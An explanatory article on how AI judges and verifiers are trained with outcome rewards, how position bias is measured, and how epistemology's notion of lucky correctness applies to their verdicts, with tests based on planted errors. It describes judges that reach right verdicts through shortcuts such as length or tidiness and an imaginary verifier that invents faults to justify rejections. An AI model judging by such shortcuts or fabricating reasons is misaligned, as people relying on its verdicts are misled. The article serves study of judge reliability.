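# Outcome rewards and lucky correctness in trained AI judges and verifiers

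## How AI judges and verifiers are trained

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the answers of other AI models. It is given a question, one or more answers, and instructions for grading or comparing them, and it writes text that ends in a verdict, such as "A is better" or "7 out of 10". Many judges give reasons before the verdict, in a passage called a rationale. A verifier is a judge whose verdict is whether an answer or a proof is correct.

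A generative reward model is a judge that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, which is then used as a reward to train another model. The older alternative, the scalar reward model, gives no reasons. It replaces the text-producing end of a language model with a layer that outputs a single number, as *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) explains.

Developers use AI judges for three purposes. One is scoring benchmarks, since human grading is slow and expensive. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes how Zheng and colleagues, in their 2023 work on the chatbot tests MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, prompted GPT-4 to score answers or compare them in pairs. Judges now grade hard mathematics too. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to grade its model's proofs on 133 olympiad-style problems.

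A judge can also choose which answer to keep when a model writes many answers to one question. *Reward Reasoning Model* did this with a knockout tournament, which takes 31 pairwise comparisons for 32 answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its larger judge chose a correct answer 89.8% of the time, compared with 56.9% for GPT-4o.

The last use is rewarding another model, called the policy, as it is trained with reinforcement learning. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how the developers of the model CompassMax-V3 first train a judge and freeze it. The policy then earns a reward of 1 if the judge rates its answer at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

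### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

A developer could train a judge to imitate good rationales, but someone has to produce those rationales first. Reinforcement learning needs only a label giving the right verdict for each training case. The approach comes from work on problem solving. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct final answers in mathematics and coding but did not constrain the content of its reasoning, because the developers suspected that human-defined patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

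Carried over to judging, one round of training runs like this:

1. The developer takes a case with a known label, say two answers of which A is the better.
2. The judge produces several separate judgments of that case, often five or eight. It draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the rationales differ and the verdicts may differ too.
3. Each judgment earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. This is the outcome reward.
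4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the group.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of the better judgments becomes more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable.

The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its central quantity is the advantage A of each judgment:

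A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the judgment's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the rewards in its group. Suppose three of five judgments are right. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right judgment has an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. If only one of the five is right, its advantage is +2 and the other four have −0.5 each. When a share p of the group is right, each right judgment has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). Training therefore reinforces a rare success strongly, while a case that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing, because every reward equals the mean.

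GRPO also limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in an update, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Variants are common. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), for instance, reports runs that subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation.

The quality of a judge depends most on which tokens receive the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token of the output, so a judge's whole rationale is reinforced or discouraged according to its verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as "a single scalar determined only by the accuracy of the final verdict".

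A judge might be trained on two solutions to an algebra problem, with the label "A is better". One judgment reworks the algebra, finds a sign error in B and chooses A. Another remarks that A is longer and neater, and also chooses A. If three of the five judgments in the group are right, both of these get +0.82 on every token, so training makes the remark about layout more likely, just as it does the discovery of the error. A third judgment also finds the sign error, but then confuses the two solutions and answers "B". It gets −1.22 on every token, including those that correctly identify the mistake.

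Hong and colleagues point out that the reward still shapes a judge's choice of criteria indirectly, through whether that choice leads to a correct verdict. Over thousands of cases, training makes the judge less likely to use criteria that often lead to wrong verdicts. But unless the developer adds a reward that also checks the reasons, training favors criteria only for their accuracy on the training cases.

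Measured by accuracy, the method works well. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared ways of training a small judge, with 4 billion parameters, to pick the better of two short stories. Before training it agreed with the labels 60.0% of the time. Imitating the rationales of a larger model brought it to 64.7%, and GRPO on verdicts to 83.2%. (The labels came from another trained judge, so the figures measure agreement with that judge and not with human readers.)

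### J1 as an example

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe at Meta to two of the company's open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. To avoid paying people to compare answers, they created 22,000 labelled pairs synthetically. About 17,000 start from requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 from problems in MATH.

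Each training pair includes an answer written or chosen to be worse. For a WildChat request, a language model wrote a "noisy" variant of the request and answered that variant. This answer is treated as worse than a good answer to the original request. For a MATH problem, the worse answer is a model's solution that doesn't reach the known result.

The labels thus depend on how the answers were produced. Nobody read the WildChat pairs and chose the better answer, and an answer to a slightly altered request may sometimes be better. The construction also favors some ways of judging over others. A judge can get a WildChat pair right by spotting which answer strays from the request, whatever that answer's other merits.

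Under the prompt, the judge must set out its criteria, compare the two answers in detail, write a reference answer where that helps, and then choose A or B, with no ties. It must also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The main reward, applied to five judgments per case, is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, whether or not the judge followed these instructions. Whitehouse and colleagues found criteria, reference answers and rechecks of correctness in the trained judges' rationales, all of which the judges were prompted to include.

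Rewarding correct formatting brought no noticeable improvement, and neither did penalizing wrong verdicts. The second result is unsurprising because the algorithm computes advantages by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and −1.

Several other judges from 2025 follow the same plan. *RM-R1* (2025) and *Reward Reasoning Model* reward only the correctness of the verdict. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also gives points for format and for matching the label's numerical scores, but none for the content of the reasons.

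### Swapping the order of the answers

Judges that compare two answers are known to have position bias, which means their verdict can change when the answers are swapped. Whitehouse and colleagues trained on every pair in both orders to counter this. They then tested for the bias on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, science, coding and other areas where correctness can be checked.

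The 8B judge chose correctly in 59.2% of cases with the answers in one order and in 58.4% with the order reversed, but it was right in both orders in only 39.1% of cases. About a third of its correct verdicts therefore depended on the order, even though its overall accuracy barely changed. The judge always took the most probable next token in this test, so random sampling can't explain the reversals.

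Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version with a stricter reward, which is 1 only when the judge is right in both orders. The table gives their results on PPE Correctness. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of verdicts correct in the first order that became wrong after the swap.

| Judge | Right, first order | Right, reversed order | Right in both | Correct verdicts lost in the swap |
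|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before judge training | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 45% |
| J1 8B, each pair in one order | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 34% |
| J1 8B, each pair in both orders | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 34% |
| J1 8B, reward for consistency | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 25% |
| J1 70B, each pair in both orders | 72.9% | 72.3% | 61.2% | 16% |

A judge that guessed at random would score 50%, 50% and 25%, and would lose half its correct verdicts when the order was swapped. The untrained 8B model was close to that. Plain verdict training cut the loss from 45% to 34%, so rewarding only the outcome did not make the judge more dependent on order. Model size seems to have helped more. Showing each pair in both orders made almost no difference on this benchmark.

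The consistency reward raised the share of cases judged correctly in both orders to 43.9%, but lowered accuracy in the first order from 59.2% to 58.4%. Testing only in the first order, which is the usual way to report results on this benchmark, would therefore have ranked the more consistent judge below the other one.

The stricter consistency reward has an effect that the extra data lacked because it gives a judge nothing for always picking the answer in the same position. Under the plain reward, a judge that cannot tell which of two answers is better and always picks the first gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other. That averages one half, the same as any other way of guessing. Under the consistency reward, it gets 0. A judge that always picks the longer answer is still consistent when the order is swapped, because the lengths don't change, so the consistency reward does not discourage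 this bias.

Raychev and colleagues added a consistency bonus that doubled the reward for every correct judgment in a group if most judgments were right in each order. The judge learned nothing extra from the bonus, because it raised all those rewards by the same factor and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled it.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tested a judge that reads one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10, so the order of the answers cannot influence it. The 8B version scored the better answer higher in 53.8% of pairs, compared with 43.9% for the best pairwise version on the both-orders measure, but it gave tied scores in 9.4% of pairs.

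### Practice in late 2026

Reinforcement learning on the verdict is still the norm for training judges. Hong and colleagues (September 2026) call it "the dominant approach" and say it works well where the deciding criterion is clear-cut, as in mathematics and coding. It has also grown in scale since J1. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter judge with GRPO, using 128 cases at a time and eight judgments of each. That judge discusses the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks the pair. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a judge of the same design that compares every pair of answers the policy writes to a prompt, and these comparisons supply the policy's reward.

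Developers increasingly use such judges for tasks where no program can check the answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the production models trained with a generative reward model on these tasks. A related practice is to give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each answer. Even with a rubric, the choice of judge matters. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five judges, and its scores varied substantially depending on the judge alone.

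Most alternatives to verdict-only training try to give the judge more to learn from than one number per judgment. In *RM-OPD* (2026), judges that specialise in separate domains teach a general judge token by token. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques by human annotators. Hong and colleagues used annotators' one- or two-sentence explanations of their preferences. A copy of the judge that sees the explanation teaches a copy that doesn't. The resulting judges beat those trained on verdicts alone by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective tasks and scored close to them on objective tasks.

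Most judges are still trained on a signal that records only whether the verdict was right, not how the judge reached it. Position bias came to light because anyone can swap two answers and check whether the verdict changes. A preference for length, confident tone or familiar phrasing is harder to detect, and it can lead to a correct verdict even if the judge never really checked the answer. A correct verdict from a judge trained this way therefore doesn't show whether the judge detected what makes the answer good or bad, or was lucky.

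## What makes a correct verdict lucky

Being right by luck is an old subject in epistemology, the study of knowledge, and the stock example is a stopped clock. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) describes someone who thinks a stopped clock is running and happens to look at it when it shows the right time. That person's belief about the time is true, but it isn't knowledge.

Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell used the clock only to show that knowledge is more than true belief. Griffin also shows how to give the believer a good reason to trust the clock, by supposing that a repairer has just returned it with an assurance that it works perfectly. The belief would then be well supported as well as true, but it would still be true only by luck.

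*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) made this a general problem for the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one of its two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either fact.

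In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith also has a friend, Brown, whose whereabouts he doesn't know. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Smith is justified and right in both cases, but his reasons are unconnected to what makes his belief true. He counted the coins in the pocket of a candidate who did not get the job. If the successful candidate had been carrying nine coins, Smith would have reached the same conclusion and been wrong. Similarly, the stopped clock will mislead anyone who consults it an hour later.

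One proposed repair is to require that the justification contain nothing false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* reports a counterexample by Brian Skyrms. Pete strikes a match and expects it to light because that brand always has. This match is defective and friction could not light it, but a burst of radiation lights it at that moment. Pete is right by luck, even though all his evidence is true. Peter Klein has argued, more controversially, that a false step in a justification can be harmless. Someone who correctly expects a Monday appointment because they believe the secretary mentioned it on Friday may know about the appointment even if the secretary mentioned it on Thursday.

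A correct verdict can be lucky even when every statement in the judge's rationale is true. A verdict may also be well grounded even though the rationale contains an error, such as placing a real algebra mistake in line 4 when it is in line 5.

### Harmless luck

Luck plays some part in almost everything anyone knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds of luck, identified by Peter Unger in 1968, that don't prevent knowledge. The fact may be an accident, as when a witness sees a car crash. The knower may be lucky to be alive, like the sole survivor of a plane crash, or lucky to have the necessary abilities, like someone whose brain was just missed by a bullet.

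Evidence can also come by luck. In Mylan Engel's example, a bank robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller recognises the robber as the bank's president. The teller was lucky to see the face, but knows who the robber is. Engel calls this evidential luck and contrasts it with veritic luck, in which the belief is true by luck, given the evidence. In *Getting It Right By Accident*, Yamada draws the same distinction between being lucky to know something and being right about it by luck.

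Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, explains that lucky evidence doesn't prevent knowledge, because the test is whether the basis of a belief could easily have led to a false one. A clear view of a face could not easily have led to a false belief, even if the teller got that view by luck.

So variation between an AI judge's judgments doesn't by itself show that a correct verdict was lucky. Suppose a judge produces eight judgments of one solution, and only one of them recomputes line 6, which contains a sign error. It was luck that this judgment included the calculation, because random sampling decided what the judge wrote. But once the judge had recomputed the line, it was not luck that its verdict of "incorrect" was right. If another judgment reaches the same verdict because the solution looks untidy, it is luck that those grounds led to the right verdict.

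The boundary is not entirely settled. In Gilbert Harman's example, Jill reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. Officials have since denied it on television, and Jill would normally have seen the denial but missed it. Engel holds that Jill knows about the assassination, because the report was reliable and she was lucky only in the evidence she had. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hamid Vahid disagrees, because Jill could easily have lost her justification for the belief. A similar doubt arises about a verifier that finds a real error but would have withdrawn its objection if the prompt had included a mistaken answer key.

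### Luck that intervenes and luck in the surroundings

A belief can also be true by luck in two ways. Pritchard (2010), in *Achievements, Luck and Value*, illustrates them with a skilled archer. In one case, a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another gust blows it back onto the target. This is intervening luck, because something came between the archer's skill and the hit. In the other, nothing disturbs the arrow, but the archer has unknowingly chosen the only target on the range that no force field protects. This is environmental luck, because the archer's skill produced the hit, but in surroundings where it would nearly always have failed.

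Gettier's cases involve intervening luck. The best-known case of environmental luck in knowledge comes from Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). Henry is driving through the country, sees a barn in good light and believes it is a barn. He doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at a real one. His eyesight is fine and the barn itself causes his belief, but most people hesitate to say that he knows it is a barn.

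Goldman explains the hesitation through relevant alternatives. To know that something is a barn, a person must be able to distinguish the actual situation from any relevant situation in which it isn't a barn. A façade is always possible in principle, but it becomes a relevant alternative when the district is full of them. Goldman does not settle how near the façades must be, and asks whether a single one in Sweden would count.

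Philosophers disagree about whether environmental luck destroys knowledge. *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* (Kelp, 2011) reports Ernest Sosa's view that Henry has a basic kind of knowledge, because his ability produced the true belief, but lacks the further knowledge that he can rely on this ability here. *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases* (Murata, 2024) also argues that environmental luck doesn't undermine knowledge in the way intervening luck does.

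Kelp objects with a more everyday case. A diamond expert happens to pick the one real stone from among a handful of new fakes that the expert's test cannot detect, and declares it real. Letting the expert vouch for that stone to a buyer would be unwise. This objection seems the most useful one for AI judges, since people and other models act on their verdicts. Whatever one calls the expert's state of mind, the buyer shouldn't rely on the test while those fakes are around.

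Verifiers can be lucky in both ways. In a case of intervening luck, a verifier might reject a proof because it misreads a sound inequality in line 3 as false. The proof is invalid, but the actual flaw is an unproved claim in line 9 that the verifier never examined.

Suppose a verifier tests every proposed formula on its first five cases and accepts a correct formula that passes. This check is reasonable in many collections of problems, but some wrong formulas also pass it. For example, joining every pair of n points on a circle with straight lines divides the inside into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5. The formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ fits all five values but gives 32 for n = 6, where the true maximum is 31. If the collection contains many such wrong formulas, the verifier's acceptance of a correct formula is right through environmental luck, but the same acceptance would not be lucky in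 a collection without them.

### Lucky correctness in a judge

A correct verdict is lucky if the way the judge reached it gives no good reason to expect it to be correct. This process includes the features of the answer that influenced the verdict and the processing that led from those features to the verdict, and it may differ from what the rationale describes. The definition applies to single verdicts, so a judge can be lucky in one case and not in the next. It doesn't assume that a judge has beliefs or knowledge in the human sense.

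A verdict can be lucky even if the facts could not have been different. This matters in mathematics, where a valid proof could not have been invalid. Schwarz, in *Epistemic luck*, imagines a nineteenth-century astronomer who uses Newton's laws to work out whether two asteroids will collide. The astronomer correctly concludes that they will not, but the calculated paths are wrong, and the asteroids miss each other because of an effect of general relativity. They would also miss in every similar situation, yet the astronomer is still right by luck. Schwarz locates the luck in the reasoning, which relied on a normally reasonable assumption that was false in this case. Once one knows the assumption is false, the evidence no longer supports the conclusion.

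The two conditions that philosophers most often propose for excluding luck are sensitivity and safety, which both concern what would have happened in other cases. Lucky correctness also has to be kept apart from several more familiar faults of judges:

- Low accuracy means that many verdicts are wrong. A verifier that is right on only 55% of research-level proofs may still find a real gap in one of them, and that verdict is not lucky. A verifier that rejects everything will score 95% on a set where 95% of the proofs are flawed, without detecting anything.
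- A miscalibrated judge is right more or less often than its stated confidence implies. One that always reports 99% confidence and is right 80% of the time is miscalibrated, even if it has checked every answer. A judge that flips a coin between two equally likely verdicts and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and all its correct verdicts are lucky.
- Bias is a systematic lean. A judge that favours the first answer may still notice that the second gets a date wrong, and choose the first for that reason. Bias leads to lucky correctness only if the lean itself produces the right verdict. Coin flips have no lean at all.
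- With label error, the fault is in the data. If an annotator has overlooked a gap and marked a proof as correct, a verifier that finds the gap loses its reward for a grounded verdict. A verifier that guesses "correct" matches the label, but this isn't lucky correctness, because the verdict is wrong.
- An explanation is unfaithful if it misreports what produced the verdict. A judge might reject a solution because it detected a sign error, but write that the notation is unclear. The verdict is grounded and the explanation is unfaithful. If a judge writes that it chose an answer for its length, and did, the explanation is faithful and the verdict may still be lucky.

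### Four verifiers with the same accuracy

A simple calculation shows how little accuracy reveals about luck. Take 200 solutions, 100 correct and 100 flawed, and four imaginary verifiers that each give 150 right verdicts:

- The coin-flipper works through half of the solutions and always reaches the right verdict on those. On the other half it flips a coin.
- The layout verifier accepts whatever is long and tidy. In this set, 75 of the correct solutions are long and tidy, and so are 25 of the flawed ones.
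- The difficulty verifier accepts solutions to easy problems and rejects solutions to hard ones. Here 75 of the correct solutions belong to easy problems and 75 of the flawed ones to hard problems. Whenever it rejects a solution, it invents a fault to justify the verdict.
- The fault-finder rejects a solution only when it has found a real fault. It catches half of the flawed solutions and accepts everything else.

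For the coin-flipper, let k be the share of cases in which it knows the answer. It is right in all of those and in half of the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

With k = 1/2 the accuracy is 3/4. The share of its correct verdicts that are guesses is the number of lucky successes divided by the number of all successes:

share of guesses = ((1 − k)/2) / ((1 + k)/2) = (1 − k)/(1 + k)

With k = 1/2 this is one third. Counting errors gives the same answer more quickly. The coin-flipper is wrong only when it loses a flip, and on average it wins as many flips as it loses, so its 50 errors imply about 50 lucky successes among its 150 correct verdicts. By the same reasoning, two thirds of a coin-flipper's correct verdicts are lucky if its accuracy is 60%, and one ninth are lucky if its accuracy is 90%.

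The formula assumes that a guess is right half the time. In general, if guesses succeed with probability g, accuracy is k + (1 − k)g. On a set where 80% of the solutions are flawed, a verifier can answer "flawed" whenever it has to guess and be right in 80% of those cases.

Real judges may not divide cases into known and unknown, but the formula gives a sense of scale. The 8B J1 judge trained on each pair in both orders, for instance, was right in 59.2% of cases in the first order. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it would know the answer in 18.4% of cases, and 69% of its correct verdicts would be guesses. If it also guessed independently in each order, it would be right in both orders in 38.8% of cases (18.4% plus a quarter of the remaining 81.6%). The measured figure was 39.1%. The match suggests that the judge may have guessed this way, but a judge that partly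 understood every pair, some better than others, could produce the same numbers.

The table shows the results for the four imaginary verifiers, assuming that half of the coin-flipper's known cases are correct and half are flawed, and that its flips come out evenly.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Accuracy | How it reached its 150 right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
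| Coin-flipper | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 75% | 100 by checking, 50 by chance |
| Layout verifier | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 75% | All from length and tidiness |
| Difficulty verifier | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 75% | All from the problem's difficulty |
| Fault-finder | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 75% | 50 by finding a fault, 100 by finding none |

Accuracy cannot distinguish the four verifiers, and an outcome reward gives them all the same reward. Counting the two kinds of error separately distinguishes only the fault-finder. The other three have identical results on every measure that a scorer could compute from the labels. Reading the rationales may also mislead, because the difficulty verifier names a fault each time it rejects a solution, just as the fault-finder does, and a reader has to check the solution to see that the fault isn't there.

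The fault-finder also shows that a judge can be more reliable when it rejects than when it accepts. Its rejections are always right, but only 100 of the 150 solutions it accepts are correct, so an acceptance raises the chance that a solution is correct only from one half to two thirds. Its correct acceptances are not random guesses, because it did look for faults, but it would also have accepted half of the flawed solutions.

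The four verifiers' accuracies diverge when the set of solutions changes. If every solution is long and tidy, the layout verifier accepts them all, and if half of them are flawed its accuracy falls to 50%. The same happens to the difficulty verifier if all the problems are equally hard. The fault-finder's accuracy rises to 95% if nine tenths of the solutions are correct and drops to 55% if only one tenth are, even though it is equally good at finding faults in both cases. The coin-flipper's accuracy stays at 75% as long as it still guesses on only half the solutions.

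### Whether a dependable shortcut is luck

The layout verifier's shortcut works only moderately well. Suppose instead that, in every collection tested, long, tidy solutions were correct 95% of the time and other solutions were flawed 95% of the time. The verifier's correct verdicts would then not obviously be lucky.

On one view, a correct verdict is not lucky if it rests on a reliable indirect sign. Process reliabilism, which Goldman developed in 1979, requires knowledge to come from a process that is likely to produce true beliefs. Yamada notes that when such a process produces a true belief, the belief is usually not true by accident. People rely on indirect signs all the time, and a sign that is right 95% of the time gives good reason to expect the next verdict to be right.

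A case in Baumann's *No Luck With Knowledge?* supports part of this answer. Someone sets an excellent watch by a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. A year later the watch is still accurate, and its owner reads the time from it. Baumann thinks most people would say the owner knows the time, even though the watch is right only because of the original coincidence. Similarly, training may have given a judge a shortcut based on length only because length happened to go with correct labels in the data, and the shortcut may still be dependable. But Baumann concludes that the owner's knowledge is itself lucky, so the case is clearer support for the value of a dependable source than for the claim that the luck has gone.

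The opposite answer is that a high success rate doesn't remove luck. In Yamada's example, Jim holds one ticket in a large lottery and concludes from the odds that it will lose. Adding tickets makes this reasoning as reliable as one likes, but most people would still deny that Jim knows his ticket will lose. Pritchard adds that someone who reads the result in a good newspaper does know it, even if a misprint is more likely than a win. The difference is probably that the newspaper's report depends on which ticket won, whereas the odds are the same for every ticket. A verdict based on layout resembles Jim's reasoning because it relies on what is usually true of long, tidy solutions and would be the same whether or not this one contained a mistake.

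Goldman's barn example gives another reason for doubt. Looking from the road is a reliable way to identify barns until someone puts up fake barn façades. A judge's shortcut also depends on its surroundings, which can change. The clearest case is when a policy is trained to earn the judge's approval and long, tidy wrong answers become more common.

The two answers conflict less once we specify the range of cases in which the shortcut is supposed to be reliable. Baumann observes that the same belief can count as lucky under one description of the situation and not under another. If layout reliably goes with correctness within a range of cases, a correct verdict based on layout is not lucky under the definition above, because there is good reason to expect it to be right. The same verdict is lucky over a wider range that includes many polished but flawed solutions. Under either description the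 verdict is ungrounded, since the judge never detected what makes the solution correct or flawed. A developer who only wants to rank ordinary answers may accept that, but someone who needs to know whether a particular polished proof has a hole cannot, because this verifier gives a long, tidy proof the same verdict either way.

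## Sensitivity, or whether the judge would notice a wrong answer

If a verifier would accept a polished proof with or without a hole in it, its acceptance is insensitive to the hole. Philosophers use the term in nearly the same way, calling a verdict sensitive if the judge would not have given it had it been false.

The idea goes back at least to Fred Dretske's essay "Conclusive Reasons" (1971). The Information Philosopher's *Fred Dretske* quotes the essay's condition for a reason R to be conclusive for a claim P: "R would not be the case unless P were the case." Length and tidiness fail this condition as reasons for accepting a solution, because a wrong solution can be just as long and tidy. Finding that an answer fits when substituted into the original equation meets the condition, because a wrong answer would not fit.

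Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge on a similar condition in 1981. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint, starts from a person who truly believes p and adds two requirements:

- Sensitivity: if p were false, the person would not believe it.
- Adherence: if p were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets both requirements "tracks" the truth, in Nozick's term. Sensitivity concerns only situations in which p is false but as little else as possible has changed. Adherence requires more than a true belief in the actual situation, because it also covers slightly different situations in which p is still true.

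Nozick's examples show why both sensitivity and adherence are needed. Suppose two people are in my office and I have good evidence that the first owns a Ford. The first doesn't, but the second, a stranger, does. My belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true but not sensitive, because I would have held it even if the stranger hadn't owned one. In the other example, a man floats in a tank while psychologists give him beliefs by stimulating his brain, and one happens to be that he is floating in a tank. This belief is sensitive, because he wouldn't hold it if he weren't in the tank. But it isn't adherent, because the psychologists could just as easily have given him a different belief while he floated there.

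Nozick later had to add a clause about method. Suppose a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still seems to know he is well, because she can see him. Melchior (2022) gives the amended condition in *Précis on Knowing and Checking*: in the nearest situations where p is false and the person uses the same method to settle whether p, that method does not lead them to believe p. The grandmother's method is looking, and looking at a sick grandson would not have convinced her that he was well.

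The clause matters for AI judges because they often work alongside other checks. If a separate program discards solutions with the wrong final answer before the verifier reads them, the whole system may reject a wrong solution that the verifier would have accepted. Testing the verifier's own sensitivity means giving it that solution directly, with the same prompt and settings as before.

### A worked example

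A verifier receives this solution to 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5: "Expanding gives 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, so x = 17." The solution is correct, and the verifier accepts it. Changing one sign and carrying the mistake forward produces a wrong solution: "Expanding gives 3x + 12 = 2x + 5, so x = −7." The two versions have the same number of characters and the same layout.

A verifier that substitutes the answer into the equation gets 39 on both sides for x = 17, but −33 and −9 for x = −7. It therefore accepts the first version and rejects the second, so its acceptance of the first is sensitive. A verifier that accepts the first version because it is neat also accepts the second, so its acceptance is not sensitive.

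To test adherence, the tester rewords the correct solution as "Multiply out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5. Hence x is 17." The mathematics is unchanged, so a verifier whose verdicts depend on correctness should still accept it.

### Sensitivity as a rate

Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, replaces Nozick's "would" with conditional probabilities. Leaving aside some refinements, someone who truly believes p tracks it if

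P(does not believe p | p is false) > s

P(believes p | p is true) > t

The thresholds s and t depend on how much false positives and false negatives matter to whoever is assessing the belief. In *Tracking Truth*, a review of Roush's earlier book, Arló-Costa (2006) reports that the book set both thresholds at 0.95.

For a verifier, let p be "this solution is correct". Sensitivity is then the share of wrong solutions that the verifier does not accept, and adherence is the share of correct solutions that it does accept. A verifier that accepts 8 of 200 wrong solutions has a sensitivity of 96% and passes the 0.95 threshold. One that accepts 20 has 90% and fails. (Medical statisticians use the word differently. For a test that is meant to identify correct solutions, they would call the first figure specificity and the second sensitivity.)

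Roush prefers probabilities partly because the situation most similar to the real one isn't always the one that matters for judging whether someone knows something. Someone looks at a tree and believes it is there. In one imagined situation, a cosmic ray has vaporised the tree and looks exactly like it from that distance. In another, landscapers have removed the tree. The cosmic-ray situation is physically more like the real one, but it is far too improbable to cast doubt on what the observer knows. Conditional probability gives it little weight because each way of being wrong counts in proportion to how likely it is.

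However, the rate depends heavily on which wrong solutions are in the sample. Of the four imaginary verifiers with 75% accuracy, the one that went by layout rejected 75 of the 100 flawed solutions, because most of them happened to be short or untidy. Its sensitivity on that set is therefore 75%, the same as that of the verifier that really worked through half of the solutions. Arló-Costa objects that conditional probabilities follow a different logic from Nozick's conditionals, so using them changes the subject. The difference has practical consequences for the layout verifier. Nozick would ask what it would do with this same long, tidy solution if the solution were wrong, and it would accept it.

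A useful test therefore takes something from each. It measures a rate, as Roush does, but among wrong solutions that closely resemble right ones.

### Planting an error

Testers can make such solutions themselves:

1. Take a correct solution that the verifier accepts.
2. Change one thing that makes it wrong, leaving length, layout and tone alone.
3. Give the altered solution to the same verifier and record whether it now rejects it.
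4. Separately, reword the original without changing its meaning, and record whether the verifier still accepts it.

Step 3 tests sensitivity and step 4 adherence. If the verifier samples its text at random, each version needs several runs.

For a rejection, the tester reverses the sensitivity test by repairing the flaw and checking whether the verifier still rejects the work. In the earlier example, the verifier rejects a proof because it misreads a sound inequality in line 3, when the real gap is in line 9. It still rejects the proof after the tester fills the gap, so its original verdict was insensitive. With a judge that compares two answers, the tester can plant a serious error in the preferred answer and see whether the preference changes.

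*FormalRewardBench* (2026) contains planted errors in proofs written for Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. One correct proof that n + 0 = n cites a rule called add_zero. The flawed version cites zero_add, the rule that 0 + n = n, and is otherwise identical. A verifier has to know which rule is which to tell the two apart. Other alterations are much cruder, such as one that replaces the Lean proof with a few lines of Python, which a verifier could reject without doing any mathematics.

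The planted error also has to be real. Another of the benchmark's examples is a longer proof of n + 0 = n that ends with the command linarith, with a comment that this command cannot finish the proof. But linarith is designed to prove linear equations and inequalities, so it should be able to prove this one. If so, the "flawed" proof is valid and a verifier is right to accept it.

The next table applies both tests to the correct solutions that each imaginary verifier accepted. It assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, that the rewording doesn't change the layout, and that the coin-flipper works through the same solutions each time but flips the coin again for the others.

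| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | Rejected after an error is planted | Rejected after rewording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 75 | 83% | 17% | 67 points |
| Layout verifier | 75 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Difficulty verifier | 75 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Fault-finder | 100 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

The layout and difficulty verifiers matched the coin-flipper on every measure based on the original labels, but they are now easy to identify because they never detect a planted error.

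The coin-flipper's 83% overstates how often it notices errors. Of its 75 correct acceptances, 50 came from working through the solution and 25 from a coin flip. It catches the planted error in all 50, but it also rejects about half of the other 25 because the new flip comes out differently. The rewording test measures this noise, because rewording gives the verifier no good reason to change its verdict. Subtracting that test's 17% from 83% leaves two thirds, the share of correct acceptances that came from checking.

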